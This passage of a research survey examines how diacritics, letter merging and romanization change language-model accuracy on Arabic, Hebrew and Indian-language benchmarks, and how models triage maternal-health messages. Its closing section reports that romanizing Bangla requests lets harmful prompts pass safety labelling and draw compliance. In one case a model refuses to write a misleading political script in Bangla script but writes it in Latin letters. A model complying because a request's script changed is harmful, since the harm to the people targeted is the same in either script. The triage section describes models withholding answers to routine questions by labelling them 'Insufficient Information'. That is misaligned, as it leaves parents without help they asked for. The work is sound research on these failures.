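| ALLaM | 1.4 → 2.7 → 4.0 | 63.5 | 63.6 | 58.9 |
| Fanar | 2.4 → 4.2 → 6.7 | 65.1 | 65.2 | 58.6 |
| Jais Chat | 1.9 → 5.0 → 9.3 | 59.8 | 60.1 | 47.6 |
| Jais 2 Chat | 1.9 → 5.5 → 10.1 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 50.4 |
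| Aya-Expanse | 2.2 → 4.6 → 7.8 | 59.8 | 59.9 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 2.6 → 4.2 → 5.8 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3 | 2.4 → 4.7 → 7.8 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o | 2.4 → 4.1 → 6.3 | 87.3 | 87.2 | 86.5 |
| Average | | 62.7 | 62.8 | 56.2 |

Removing the original marks made almost no difference to accuracy, largely because there were few to remove. Marks appeared on 1.5% of the words in ArabCulture, 1.2% in AraTrust and 19% in ArabicMMLU. On the 3,120 questions with at least one mark, average accuracy was 67.4% with the marks and 67.0% without them. Inoue and colleagues cite this small gap as a reason to question the habit of stripping marks from Arabic text before processing it.

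Full marking lowered average accuracy by 6.6 points, and the loss was statistically significant in 23 of 27 comparisons. This average understates the effect because it includes ArabCulture, where six of the nine models had little accuracy to lose. They scored between 35% and 37% on the original text, barely above guessing on questions with three options. On the other two benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 63.1% to 54.7% and from 81.9% to 72.0%.

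### More tokens, but not always more errors

Jais Chat and GPT-4o both break marked words into many tokens, but Jais Chat's scores fell much more. Only seven entries in its vocabulary contain a vowel mark, so its tokenizer splits most marks into separate bytes. A fully marked word takes 9.3 tokens on average, more than its number of characters. Jais Chat lost 12.5 points overall and 23 points on AraTrust. GPT-4o lost only 0.7 points, although its tokenizer also uses more than two and a half times as many tokens for fully marked words as for unmarked ones.

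The two models differ in so many ways that this comparison can't isolate the tokenizer's effect. The other models don't show a simple relationship between token count and points lost either. Jais 2 Chat uses the most tokens but lost half as much as Jais Chat. Qwen3 and Aya-Expanse both use 7.8 tokens for a fully marked word and lost 3.0 and 6.6 points respectively, while Llama-3.1 uses 5.8 and lost 12.4. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for unmarked text. Arabic took about 2.4 tokens per word, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 for English, but some models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, stayed fairly stable.

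Inoue and colleagues also checked whether marked and unmarked words share tokens. On a scale from 0 (no shared tokens) to 1 (identical sets), the overlap was 0.01 for ALLaM and 0.13 for Llama-3.1, yet ALLaM lost less than half as much accuracy as Llama-3.1. So a model can connect two spellings of a word that share almost no tokens, presumably because its training data contained both.

In the open models, the numerical representations of a word with and without marks start out different and become nearly identical in the middle layers. The representations of unrelated words also become very similar in those layers, so the match is weak evidence that the models treat the two forms as the same word.

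Hebrew marks are also expensive. Gorman and Pinter counted the tokens in a sentence of eight words about a zebra that gets up on Sunday morning and takes off its pyjamas:

| Tokenizer | With vowel marks | Marks stripped |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 98 | 42 |
| Multilingual BERT | 58 | 20 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 42 | 17 |

In one sentence, LLaMA uses about 12 tokens per word with vowel marks and five without. In a verse from the Quran, removing the marks cut LLaMA's count from 62 tokens to 28. These counts come from single sentences and older tokenizers, and they measure how much processing the text requires, not how well a model understands it.

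### Are the added marks wrong or just unfamiliar?

The program that produced the fully marked Arabic questions gets 88.9% of words right, so about one word in nine has at least one wrong mark. A 20-word question has about two wrong words on average, and if the errors are spread at random, only about one such question in ten has none. Some errors affect only a grammatical ending, but others can turn "writer" into "he corresponded". Incorrect marks may therefore account for part of the 6.6-point loss.

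GPT-4o's score barely fell on the same faulty questions, so the wrong marks can't have made many of them impossible to answer, though they may still have misled weaker models. GPT-4o isn't always this robust. *When Similar Means Different* (Liang, Abo Mokh and Alhafni, 2026) reports that it lost 30 points when marks were added automatically to pairs of Arabic and Hebrew sentences. The next section describes that test.

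In the ArabicMMLU questions that already had marks, dense marking by the original writers apparently did little harm. Average accuracy on these questions was 65.5% with the original marks, 65.2% without them and 55.5% after automatic marking. Their marked words have 3.1 marks each, nearly as many as the 3.6 in the automatically marked version, and make up 19% of all the words in the benchmark, so some of the questions must contain long, densely marked passages. However, the marks may be concentrated in reading passages, with the question itself unmarked, and the paper doesn't break down the results by density. Testing models on questions marked by experts would settle whether dense marking itself lowers accuracy.

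*What the Query Remembers* (Zouak, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find a classical Arabic poem from a description of its content. The models turn each text into a list of numbers and look for the closest match. The 3,500 poems in the collection came with vowel marks, so the experiment needed no automatic marking. The researchers wrote 258 descriptions in ordinary Arabic. The table gives the percentage of descriptions for which the right poem was among the first five results.

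| Search model | Marks kept | Marks removed | Marks removed and letters merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| jina-v3 | 17.8 | 52.3 | 43.4 |
| gte | 2.3 | 48.8 | 46.9 |
| LaBSE | 9.3 | 36.8 | 33.3 |

With the marks in place, gte found almost nothing. Removing them, along with a decorative stroke that stretches words, raised the three scores by 27 to 47 points. Faulty automatic marking can't explain these gains. But the test compares marked poems with unmarked descriptions, so the same word often has different tokens in the two texts. Part of the loss comes from this mismatch and might not occur if both texts had marks.

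### Lost information and unfamiliar form

These results show that missing information and unfamiliar spelling cause errors separately. The two are easy to confuse in Yorùbá or Vietnamese, because stripping diacritics removes information and also produces spellings that are rare in some models' training data. In Arabic, full marking adds information, most of it correct, but makes the spelling less familiar, and accuracy falls. The drop in Adebambo's test on Yorùbá names and dates was also due to unfamiliar spelling, and it disappeared once the model had trained on stripped copies.

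The two causes need different remedies. Training on more varied text can teach a model unfamiliar spellings, but the model still can't recover a distinction that neither the spelling nor the context shows. In that case, the writer has to supply the mark.

The balance would differ for a task that depends directly on the vowels, such as reading a text aloud. None of the three benchmarks includes such a task, and a model can usually answer an exam question in Arabic without working out every short vowel.

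### Tests on Hebrew homographs

Hebrew is usually written without vowel marks, so a model has to use context to tell apart homographs, which are words with the same spelling but different pronunciations. For example, ספר can be read as *sefer* ("book") or *sapar* ("hairdresser"). In *ReNikud*, Melichov, Kolani and Alper (2026) tested this ability by asking models to transcribe Hebrew sentences into phonetic symbols. One sentence, which means "He read an interesting book while he was sitting at a women's hairdresser's", uses ספר first as *sefer* and then as *sapar*.

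The table shows the percentage of words with at least one error among 203 homographs and among 1,539 words in ordinary sentences. ReNikud is a small model the researchers trained specifically for Hebrew pronunciation.

| Model | Errors on homographs (%) | Errors in ordinary sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| Claude-Fable-5 | 8.9 | 11.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12.8 | 39.0 |
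| GPT-5.5 | 22.2 | 29.5 |
| ReNikud | 18.2 | 11.6 |

The best models resolved over 90% of the homographs correctly. Gemini may have had an advantage because it helped write the homograph sentences, but Claude-Fable-5 came close without having helped. The error rates probably overstate how often the models chose the wrong word, because misplaced stress also counts as an error. Three of the four large models also made more mistakes in ordinary sentences than on homographs, so much of their difficulty must lie in writing phonetic symbols rather than in resolving ambiguity.

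The sentences were also written to make the intended reading clear. A short message such as "I'm looking for a good ספר" lacks that context, so no model can reliably determine whether the writer wants a book or a barber.

Experience with other software is mixed. Gorman and Pinter report that when colleagues in the social sciences ran unmarked transcripts from Hebrew speech recognizers through programs that analyse grammar, the programs often made mistakes that vowel marks would have prevented. This report is anecdotal and gives no figures. Roth, Turetzky and Adi (2024), in *A Language Modeling Approach to Diacritic-Free Hebrew TTS*, got good results with a speech synthesizer trained directly on unmarked text. Listeners gave it 4.4 out of 5 for saying the right words, against 3.8 and 2.4 for two systems that first predicted the marks. But it was trained on about 4,500 hours of Hebrew speech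 and the other two on 30 hours or less, so the amount of data may matter more than the missing marks.

### Merging Arabic letters

Besides removing vowel marks, Arabic software often merges letters that writers tend to confuse. Many people leave the hamza (the glottal-stop sign) off an alif (the letter for long *ā*) or type a final *yāʾ* without its dots, so one word appears under several spellings. This is the splitting problem described earlier. *alkhder at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), a project on translation into Arabic dialects, lists typical rules. The last column gives examples of word pairs that become identical.

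| Original letters | Replacement | Words that merge |
|---|---|---|
| أ إ آ (U+0623, U+0625, U+0622) | ا (U+0627) | أذان (*adhān*, "call to prayer") and آذان (*ādhān*, "ears") |
| ى (U+0649) | ي (U+064A) | على (*ʿalā*, "on") and علي (the name *ʿAlī*) |
| ة (U+0629) | ه (U+0647) | كتابة (*kitāba*, "writing") and كتابه (*kitābuhu*, "his book") |

The same rules remove the hamza from ؤ and ئ. Vowel marks are optional in Arabic, but these letters are part of the standard spelling, so removing the hamza deletes distinctions that careful writers make. None of the four Unicode normalization forms removes it.

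Merging letters can raise a translation system's score without changing its output. When the dialect project applied the rules to both its translations and the reference texts, its average spBLEU, a version of BLEU, rose by 1.56 points. The gain ranged from 0.64 for Moroccan Arabic to 2.68 for Saudi Arabic. The rules also delete vowel marks and extra spaces, so merging letters may not account for the whole gain. Ignoring such differences is reasonable for dialects, which have no single standard spelling, but in standard Arabic it would hide real spelling mistakes.

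The effect is more lasting if the merging is built into a tokenizer. *AraToken* (2025), a tokenizer project for Qwen3, converts all forms of alif to the plain letter, turning إلى ("to") into الى and آلاف ("thousands") into الاف. A model that receives all its Arabic through such a tokenizer never gets an example of إ or آ, so it can't learn to write either.

In the last column of the poetry search table, merging letters after the marks were gone lowered the scores by another 1.9 to 8.9 points, which suggests that merging can also hurt comprehension. The evidence is limited, because this step also deleted all non-Arabic characters and the smallest loss was only five of the 258 descriptions. On a stricter measure, gte improved, returning the right poem first for 31.8% of descriptions, up from 25.6%. Zouak and colleagues ended up merging letters only for BM25, a keyword method that compares exact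 strings and would otherwise treat a word with a missing hamza as a different word.

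## Romanized text and whether models still carry out the task

Romanization replaces the whole script, whereas the Arabic cleaning rules merge only a few pairs of letters. How this affects the information in a text depends on the method. Some schemes preserve every letter of the original. In ordinary typing, some different words end up with the same spelling and other words get several spellings, but romanization sometimes makes the meaning clearer.

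### Reversible and everyday romanization

In a reversible scheme, each letter of the original script has its own Latin equivalent, so a program can convert the text back without loss. Buckwalter is one such scheme for Arabic, and ISO 15919, an international standard, covers Hindi, Bangla and other Indian languages. People rarely use these schemes in messages. They choose Latin letters that suggest the sound, and Arabic speakers add numerals for sounds that English and French lack, such as 7 for ح, a strong *h*. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) calls this everyday Arabic style Arabizi.

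The table compares the two methods, using Buckwalter for Arabic and ISO 15919 for Hindi:

| Word | Reversible scheme | Everyday spellings |
|---|---|---|
| مطار, "airport" | mTAr | matar, mtar, ma6ar |
| مطر, "rain" | mTr | matar, mtar, ma6ar |
| टीका, "vaccine" | ṭīkā | tika, teka |
| टिका, "rested" | ṭikā | tika |

Everyday typing both splits one word into several spellings and merges different words into one spelling. The Arabic word for "airport" has several romanized spellings, each of which can also mean "rain". Keleg and colleagues give *matar* as an example of this ambiguity. The other spellings follow common habits, such as dropping a vowel or writing 6 for the emphatic *ṭ*. In the Hindi health messages discussed below, "vaccine" appears as both *tika* and *teka*, and *tika* can also stand for a different word with a short *i*.

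A single phrase can have dozens of romanized spellings. Keleg and colleagues cite a collection of Algerian comments with 69 versions of *in shāʾ Allāh*, "God willing". The variation follows some patterns, though. Algerian writers used *ch*, as in French, about ten times as often as *sh* for the same sound.

Everyday romanization can also add information. Someone who types *katib* ("writer") or *katab* ("he corresponded") supplies the vowel that كاتب leaves out. Arabizi often includes short vowels that Arabic script omits, although writers are inconsistent. "My love" can be *7abibi*, *7abebe*, *7bibi* or *7bbi*.

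Romanized text is common enough to matter. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a 2014 study of social media content that mixed Hindi and English, in which 93% of Hindi speakers' posts were in Latin letters and 3% were in Devanagari. Latin letters may be much less common in other kinds of writing.

### Bangla in three romanizations

For *5-Dialects-BN*, Jawad, Jim and colleagues (2026) collected 6,000 online sentences in five Bangla dialects and paired each with a romanized version. They asked seven models to translate a sample into English and label each sentence as subjective or objective. The table shows the five models that produced reasonable translations without examples in the prompt.

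| Model | Translation BLEU, Bangla script | Translation BLEU, romanized | Subjectivity F1, Bangla script | Subjectivity F1, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.4 | 40.1 | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.4 | 26.4 | 54.8 | 54.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0 | 24.6 | 66.2 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5 | 26.9 | 70.6 | 67.0 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 31.9 | 21.1 | 65.1 | 59.7 |

Translation scores fell by 14% to 37%, but subjectivity scores fell by only 1% to 8%. A good translation needs nearly every word, whereas one emotional word may be enough to show that a sentence is subjective. The subjectivity scores also had less room to fall, because guessing between two labels gives an F1 of about 50.

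Jawad and colleagues attribute most of the damage to lost information. As evidence, they converted the romanized text back to Bangla script with a fixed table of letters. This left 14% to 21% of the characters wrong, and translation didn't improve. On chrF++, a score based on shared character sequences, Gemini got 62.1 with the original text, 57.8 with romanized text and 55.6 with the converted text.

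Another of their experiments points to a different cause. Gemini lost 4.6 chrF++ points with their usual romanization scheme, 4.2 with ISO 15919 and 8.9 with ITRANS, which uses capital letters to keep sounds apart. ISO 15919 preserves the distinctions that the usual scheme drops, yet it lowered the score by almost as much, so Gemini's loss must come largely from unfamiliar spelling. The failed conversion shows only that a fixed table, which ignores context, can't recover the original words.

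Writing a language in Latin letters does not in itself stop a model from carrying out a task. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) describes RomanSetu, an earlier project that deliberately romanized Indian languages for models trained mainly on English. Romanization cut the number of tokens per word by a factor of two to four, and the models performed as well on romanized text as on the original scripts in a range of tasks.

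### Arabic and Hebrew cognates

Arabic and Hebrew have many words that look or sound alike. Some are true cognates, which share an origin and overlap in meaning, such as Arabic *ward* and Hebrew *vered*, "rose". Others are false friends, such as Arabic *laḥm*, "meat", and Hebrew *leḥem*, "bread", or loanwords from other languages, such as *sushi*. Liang and colleagues tested 16 models on 1,858 such pairs in two tasks.

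In cognate identification, the model is given one Arabic and one Hebrew word and classifies the pair as true cognates, loanwords or false friends. In semantic disambiguation, it is given an Arabic and a Hebrew sentence, each about 14 words long, and decides whether the first, the second or both make sense. For true cognates and loanwords, both sentences make sense. For false friends, an annotator put the wrong word into one of the sentences, so that it describes, for example, someone buttering a slice of meat.

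Liang and colleagues presented both tasks in the original unmarked spelling, with vowel marks, in the International Phonetic Alphabet and in Latin letters. Software generated the three altered versions, so the romanized text is not the Arabizi that people type. The table shows accuracy on the original text and the change in percentage points for each altered version.

| Model | Identification: original | Vowel marks | Phonetic | Latin | Disambiguation: original | Vowel marks | Phonetic | Latin |
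|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.9 | −1.8 | −11.3 | −20.1 | 79.0 | −45.9 | −43.8 | −54.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.9 | +1.7 | −15.1 | −32.1 | 74.8 | −29.9 | −45.7 | −45.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 82.1 | −2.7 | −16.0 | −30.8 | 79.0 | −44.1 | −42.7 | −53.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 71.1 | −3.0 | −10.8 | −17.5 | 28.5 | −9.4 | −10.5 | +3.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.5 | −0.7 | −11.9 | −21.1 | 79.6 | −43.1 | −46.9 | −54.7 |
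| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.9 | −7.1 | −32.2 | −33.0 | 57.2 | −2.0 | −5.4 | −17.8 |
| Aya-23-8B | 41.4 | +0.2 | −7.8 | −7.5 | 36.2 | +3.5 | −3.5 | +16.3 |

Vowel marks barely affected identification, but they reduced GPT-5.4's disambiguation accuracy from 79% to 33%, the level of random guessing. With Latin letters, accuracy fell to 24%. "Both" is the correct answer to 1,494 of the 2,222 disambiguation questions, so a program that always answered "both" would score 67%.

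GPT-5.4 seems able to read the altered sentences, so its difficulty with them probably has another cause. When Liang and colleagues repeated the identification task with the sentences included as context, GPT-5.4 reached about 90% with vowel marks and 80% in Latin letters. Gemma-4-31B also reached about 90% with vowel marks. Both models could evidently use the marked sentences to work out what the words meant.

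The wording of the disambiguation question probably explains much of the difference. The model must say which sentence is "semantically appropriate", so a wrong vowel mark can make a sensible sentence look faulty, and a model that rejects either sentence can no longer answer "both". Wrong marks must be fairly common, since at the error rate in the Arabic exam questions to which Inoue and colleagues added vowel marks automatically, about four in five 14-word sentences would contain one. Gemma's mistakes fit this explanation. With vowel marks it leaned towards accepting only the Hebrew sentence, and with Latin letters only the Arabic one.

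Identification is less sensitive because it involves just two words, and a wrong vowel rarely changes whether they are cognates. The exam questions didn't ask models to judge the text either, which may be why GPT-4o lost less than one point on them. Testing the models on sentences with hand-checked marks would show whether this explanation is right. A faulty answer key seems unlikely, since Llama-3.3-70B lost only 2 points on the same marked sentences.

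Romanization harmed identification more than vowel marks did. It hides the original spelling, which can help reveal a loanword, and Qwen3.6-Plus misclassified loanwords as true cognates more often when they were romanized.

The results for the weaker models provide little evidence about the effect of written form. DeepSeek-v4-pro scored below chance in disambiguation even on the original text. The test limited answers to 20 tokens where a provider allowed it, which may have cut some answers short. Aya-23-8B improved by 16 points when the text was in Latin letters, but it started near chance, and a model can gain that much by answering "both" more often.

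### Sorting messages from pregnant women and parents

*Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on triage, which means deciding how urgent a message is. The sample has 3,156 WhatsApp messages to an Indian nonprofit for maternal and newborn health. Of these, 1,791 are romanized, 1,042 are in native scripts and 323 are in English. The models had to label each message "Emergency", "Non-emergency" or "Insufficient Information" and briefly explain the choice. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sarvam, which was built for Indian languages.

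Every model did worse on romanized messages. The table averages the F1 scores of the five best models.

| Language | Romanized messages | F1, usual script | F1, romanized | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 717 | 80.4 | 76.6 | 3.8 |
| Punjabi | 227 | 82.5 | 70.9 | 11.6 |
| Telugu | 383 | 79.6 | 65.5 | 14.1 |
| Nepali | 87 | 75.7 | 61.4 | 14.3 |
| Kannada | 211 | 79.8 | 63.0 | 16.8 |
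| Marathi | 166 | 76.8 | 59.8 | 17.1 |

Khullar and colleagues report an average penalty of 8.5%, within a range of 5% to 12%. These figures are percentage points, the unit the paper's abstract uses for the same range. A score of 80 would therefore drop by 8.5 points, rather than by 8.5% of 80, which is about 7 points.

The overall gap of 8.5 points is smaller than most of the gaps in the table because Hindi, which has by far the smallest gap, makes up 40% of the romanized messages but only 14% of those in the usual scripts. The overall figure is far too low an estimate for Kannada or Marathi speakers.

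Different people wrote the messages in the two scripts, so their content may differ too. To check this, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the romanized messages in their usual script. Its F1 then rose from 75.3 to 80.1, close to the 81.3 it scored on messages originally in that script. Translating the romanized messages into English raised F1 only to 77.5. Most of GPT-4o's gap between the scripts therefore comes from the written form. Unlike the fixed table used for Bangla, GPT-4o could use context to choose between possible words.

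English words in romanized messages helped the models. The five best averaged 80.3 on messages that contained some English and 70.4 on those that didn't. A word like *baby* has a standard spelling, so models can recognize it more reliably.

The labels are imperfect. Most came from a majority vote of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-80B, which were given the medical expert's reply along with the message. These three models were also among those tested. On 300 messages labelled by people with clinical training, the vote had an F1 of 89.8, but it correctly labelled only 47% of the messages that belonged under "Insufficient Information".

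### Messages that models understood but mislabelled

The "Insufficient Information" label accounts for much of the gap. Among messages that belonged in one of the other two categories, the five best models chose it for 11% of those in the usual scripts and 20% of the romanized ones. The share of missed emergencies rose much less, from 6.5% to 7.7%.

One romanized Hindi message reads *Tika kb lgega isko* ("When will this one get the vaccine?"). Claude correctly explained that the message asks about the timing of a vaccination. This is a routine question, but Claude labelled it "Insufficient Information" because the message gave no symptoms. Khullar and colleagues conclude from such cases that the models understand romanized messages but don't reliably act on that understanding.

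These explanations are weak evidence for that conclusion. The required output puts the label first, so the model writes its explanation after choosing the label. The prompts may also have encouraged the error. Their definition of "Insufficient Information" includes "vague, incomplete, or poorly written messages" that might hint at symptoms. The vaccine question contains no such hint, so the label is still wrong, but a model that treats informal spelling as poor writing might be more likely to choose it.

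A more careful test used pairs of messages with the same content in both scripts. An automatic judge read the model's reasoning and kept only the 1,527 pairs in which the model had understood both versions. F1 was still 3.8 points lower for the romanized versions:

| Language | Pairs | Romanized minus usual script, in F1 points |
|---|---|---|
| Punjabi | 324 | +0.8 |
| Telugu | 174 | −1.0 |
| Hindi | 364 | −2.0 |
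| Nepali | 257 | −4.7 |
| Marathi | 263 | −8.9 |
| Kannada | 145 | −11.2 |

This supports the idea that a model can understand a message correctly and still make the wrong decision, especially in Marathi and Kannada. In the paper's example, a patient who had colon surgery three days earlier now has stomach pain and a fever. The model understood both versions of the message, but its triage decision changed with the script.

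Some of the remaining gap may come from misunderstanding. The judge accepted reasoning that missed minor details, and a detail that seems minor can affect how urgent a case is. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on about 86% of a small sample. Models also make serious reading mistakes. In an example from the judge's instructions, a woman who is seven months pregnant writes that she can't feel her baby move, and the model thinks she is describing a seven-month-old baby.

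Khullar and colleagues also found that models were less certain about the next token in romanized messages. For GPT-OSS-20B, entropy averaged 5.6 bits per token in romanized messages and 3.6 in the usual scripts. But it was also high in English, at 4.9 bits, and models do well at triage in English. Entropy per token is a poor way to compare scripts because tokens in Indian scripts often cover only part of a character or syllable, which makes the next token easier to predict.

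Prompts that draw attention to the script can make a model perform worse. When Khullar and colleagues used a "script-aware" prompt for every message, GPT-4o recognized 56% of emergencies in romanized Hindi, down from 70%. When they used the prompt only for messages on which the model was uncertain, about a quarter of the total, GPT-4o recognized 74%.

### The estimate of two million extra errors

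Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly two million additional errors at the nonprofit:

41 million people × 56% romanized × 8.5% = about 1.95 million

The calculation treats a difference in F1 as a difference in error rate, which is a separate measure but close in this case. According to counts of right and wrong answers in the paper's appendix, GPT-4o made errors on 25.7% of messages in the usual scripts and 32.4% of romanized ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rates were 20.9% and 28.9%. These differences of 6.7 and 8.0 points would give 1.5 and 1.8 million additional errors.

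The other two numbers are less certain. The nonprofit's programmes have reached 41 million people since 2014, and the calculation assumes that each of them would send exactly one message to an AI triage system, which they might not. The 56% is the romanized share of the research sample, which Khullar and colleagues balanced by language and message length, so the share among all messages could differ.

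These two models would make about 70 to 80 more errors per 1,000 romanized messages than per 1,000 messages in the usual scripts. Many of these extra errors would be unnecessary "Insufficient Information" labels. If the service responds to that label with a follow-up question, a worried parent waits longer for an answer, but if it does nothing, the parent gets no answer.

### Format, length and language instructions

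Triage tests one simple instruction, which is to choose a label. Users also ask models to reply in three sentences, avoid a certain word or use a particular language. IFEval, an English benchmark, contains instructions of this kind that a program can check.

Several projects have extended it to other languages. *Benchmarking Hindi LLMs* (2025) has 22 types of checkable instruction in Hindi, and *IndicIFEval* (2026) covers 14 Indian languages. *M-IFEval* (2025) includes instructions about diacritics and scripts, and an Arabic version described in *Jais 2* (2026) includes instructions to add vowel marks. But these instructions concern the marks in the model's answer, not the spelling of the user's request. No published test appears to give models the same format and length instructions with and without diacritics, or in both the usual script and everyday romanization.

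The closest study is *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), which turned 700 English questions from seven tasks into romanized Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil mixed with English, at three levels of mixing. Each prompt told the model to reply in the input's language and script. The table compares accuracy on the English originals with accuracy at the highest level of mixing, and shows how many replies at that level were classified as English.

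| Model | Accuracy, English (%) | Accuracy, mixed and romanized (%) | Replies classified as English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7 | 61.2 | 40.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4 | 54.1 | 50.3 |
| Sarvam-30B | 64.2 | 56.1 | 29.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 50.1 | 47.9 | 99.7 |
| TamilLLaMA-7B | 26.9 | 27.4 | 21.3 |

Solving the task and following the language instruction seem to be separate abilities. LLaMA-3.1-8B lost only about 2 points of accuracy but, by this measure, almost always replied in English. TamilLLaMA-7B usually kept to the requested language but got most answers wrong. Adding three examples to the prompt raised accuracy by 7% to 8% and made replies in English less common, but the accuracy gap between English and mixed questions hardly changed.

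The language figures may be unreliable because the measure may misclassify romanized text as English. Two models that Das and colleagues trained on romanized examples scored 99.9% on this measure, which the paper attributes to the Latin letters in their output. The results also probably contain a copying error, because Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B have identical scores in every column. The paper compares romanized text with English rather than with Hindi or Tamil in their usual scripts, so it can't separate the effect of romanization from the effect of the language.

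Models can still follow strict format instructions when a question is romanized. *Not Truly Multilingual* (2026) tested ten models on Punjabi questions about images, written in the language's two usual scripts and in Latin letters. An English instruction told the models to output only the exact text of one option. None of the errors in any script involved stray or mixed-script characters. When the questions were in Latin letters, 99.7% of the errors were complete but wrong options, and the rest were empty replies. The paper calls the wrong options comprehension failures, but a model could also choose one because it misread the image. The instruction was always in English, so the test doesn't show whether models follow a romanized instruction.

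Free-form replies can fail in ways that a multiple-choice test would miss. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) gives examples from requests for romanized replies in Indian languages. Asked for a romantic message in Telugu, a Qwen model repeated the request. A Gemini model put a Russian word into a romanized Telugu reply about work and life. That reply scored 0.81 on an automatic similarity measure but only 3 out of 12 in a human evaluation. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often such replies occur.

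A model can answer in Latin letters even when the prompt is not romanized. When Jawad and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite dialect sentences in standard Bangla, 69.5% of its answers were in Latin letters, although the input was in Bangla script. Adding examples to the prompt reduced this to zero. Researchers who tested only romanized input might have blamed the romanization for this failure.

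Triage and classification tasks test whether a model can still choose the right label for a romanized message, and the Script Gap results suggest that models often choose the wrong one even when they have understood the message. These tasks don't test whether a model would follow instructions such as keeping to three sentences or leaving out a forbidden word. That would be fairly simple to test directly. Native speakers could retype an existing benchmark's prompts as they would in a chat, and the benchmark's own program could then check the replies for length, format and required words.

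## Safety behaviour across written forms

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and many services add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels requests and replies as safe or unsafe. An unfamiliar written form can cause three kinds of failure. Either model may fail to recognize a harmful request. A model may recognize the request but respond unsuitably, much as the models in the triage test sometimes understood a message but chose the wrong label. Or a model may refuse a harmless request that it would have answered in the usual script.

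Measuring only one of these can be misleading. A model that replied "I don't understand" to every message would never give harmful help, and one that refused every message would decline every harmful request, but neither would be useful.

### The same Bangla requests in three written forms

Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, tested recognition and response on matched prompts. They took 10,245 Bangla prompts from six public datasets and kept 2,049 of them for testing. Each prompt has a version in Bangla script, a romanized version and a code-mixed version, in which English, Hindi or Urdu words replace about 40% of the Bangla ones. The prompts fall into four levels:

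| Level | Test prompts | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 698 | not tested |
| Offensive, but with no request for harmful help | 314 | a useful answer |
| Harmful (a request for lower- or medium-risk help) | 538 | a refusal, a safe alternative, or information that only reduces harm |
| Severe (a request for high-risk help) | 499 | the same as for Harmful |

Six language models first assigned one of the four levels to every prompt. In a separate task, they replied to the 1,351 prompts above the Safe level. Two other models judged whether each reply was suitable, and a third settled their disagreements. The table gives percentages of these 1,351 prompts.

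| Model | Labelled safe: Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanized | Suitable reply: Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4 | 47.3 | 49.1 | 80.1 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2 | 46.8 | 60.7 | 79.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 |
| Command A+ | 49.2 | 57.9 | 87.8 | 78.5 | 74.9 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8 | 55.5 | 61.2 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 62.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 54.4 | 87.3 | 87.9 | 80.1 |
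| TigerLLM | 47.6 | 49.6 | 67.4 | 72.2 | 73.4 | 59.9 |
| Average | 47.0 | 49.1 | 63.4 | 78.3 | 77.0 | 68.0 |

Romanization raised the share of unsafe prompts labelled safe by 16 percentage points and lowered the share of suitable replies by 10. Mixing in words from other languages had much less effect. Gemma 4 hardly changed, while Command A+ labelled nearly nine in ten unsafe romanized prompts as safe. TigerLLM, a model built for Bangla, got worse by more than most. In one example, GPT-4.1 mini refused to write a misleading script about a political candidate when the request was in Bangla letters, but wrote it when the same request was in Latin letters.

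The models often replied suitably to prompts they had wrongly labelled safe, so a wrong label doesn't always lead to a bad reply. One possible reason is that the labelling instructions named the four levels without defining them. Still, across the 18 combinations of model and written form, better labelling went with more suitable replies, with a correlation of 0.84.

The starting figure of 47% may be too high, because Kabir and colleagues derived the levels from the source datasets' categories without checking individual prompts. For example, every prompt in the "Mental Health" category of XSafety, an earlier benchmark, counts as Harmful. By contrast, Hassan and Hossain (2026) expect a helpful answer to a question in *BanglaVeilGuard* about how to talk calmly to a friend whose negativity affects the writer's mental state. XSafety supplies 520 of the 1,351 unsafe prompts, so some of the apparent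 mistakes may have been reasonable judgements. The increase under romanization is more reliable than the starting figure, since each prompt keeps the same level in all three forms.

### Why harmful compliance barely changed

Kabir and colleagues also measured how often the models complied with Harmful and Severe requests. The average was 35.8% in Bangla script and 34.0% in Latin letters, which seems to suggest that romanization did no damage. But this average combines large changes in opposite directions:

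| Model | Complied with harmful requests (%), Bangla script | Romanized | Suitable answers to Offensive prompts (%), Bangla script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2 | 40.5 | 81.5 | 85.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3 | 41.1 | 80.3 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2 | 53.0 | 84.7 | 83.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 76.4 | 73.3 |
| Command A+ | 32.0 | 17.8 | 71.0 | 25.2 |
| TigerLLM | 39.8 | 21.9 | 75.8 | 32.8 |

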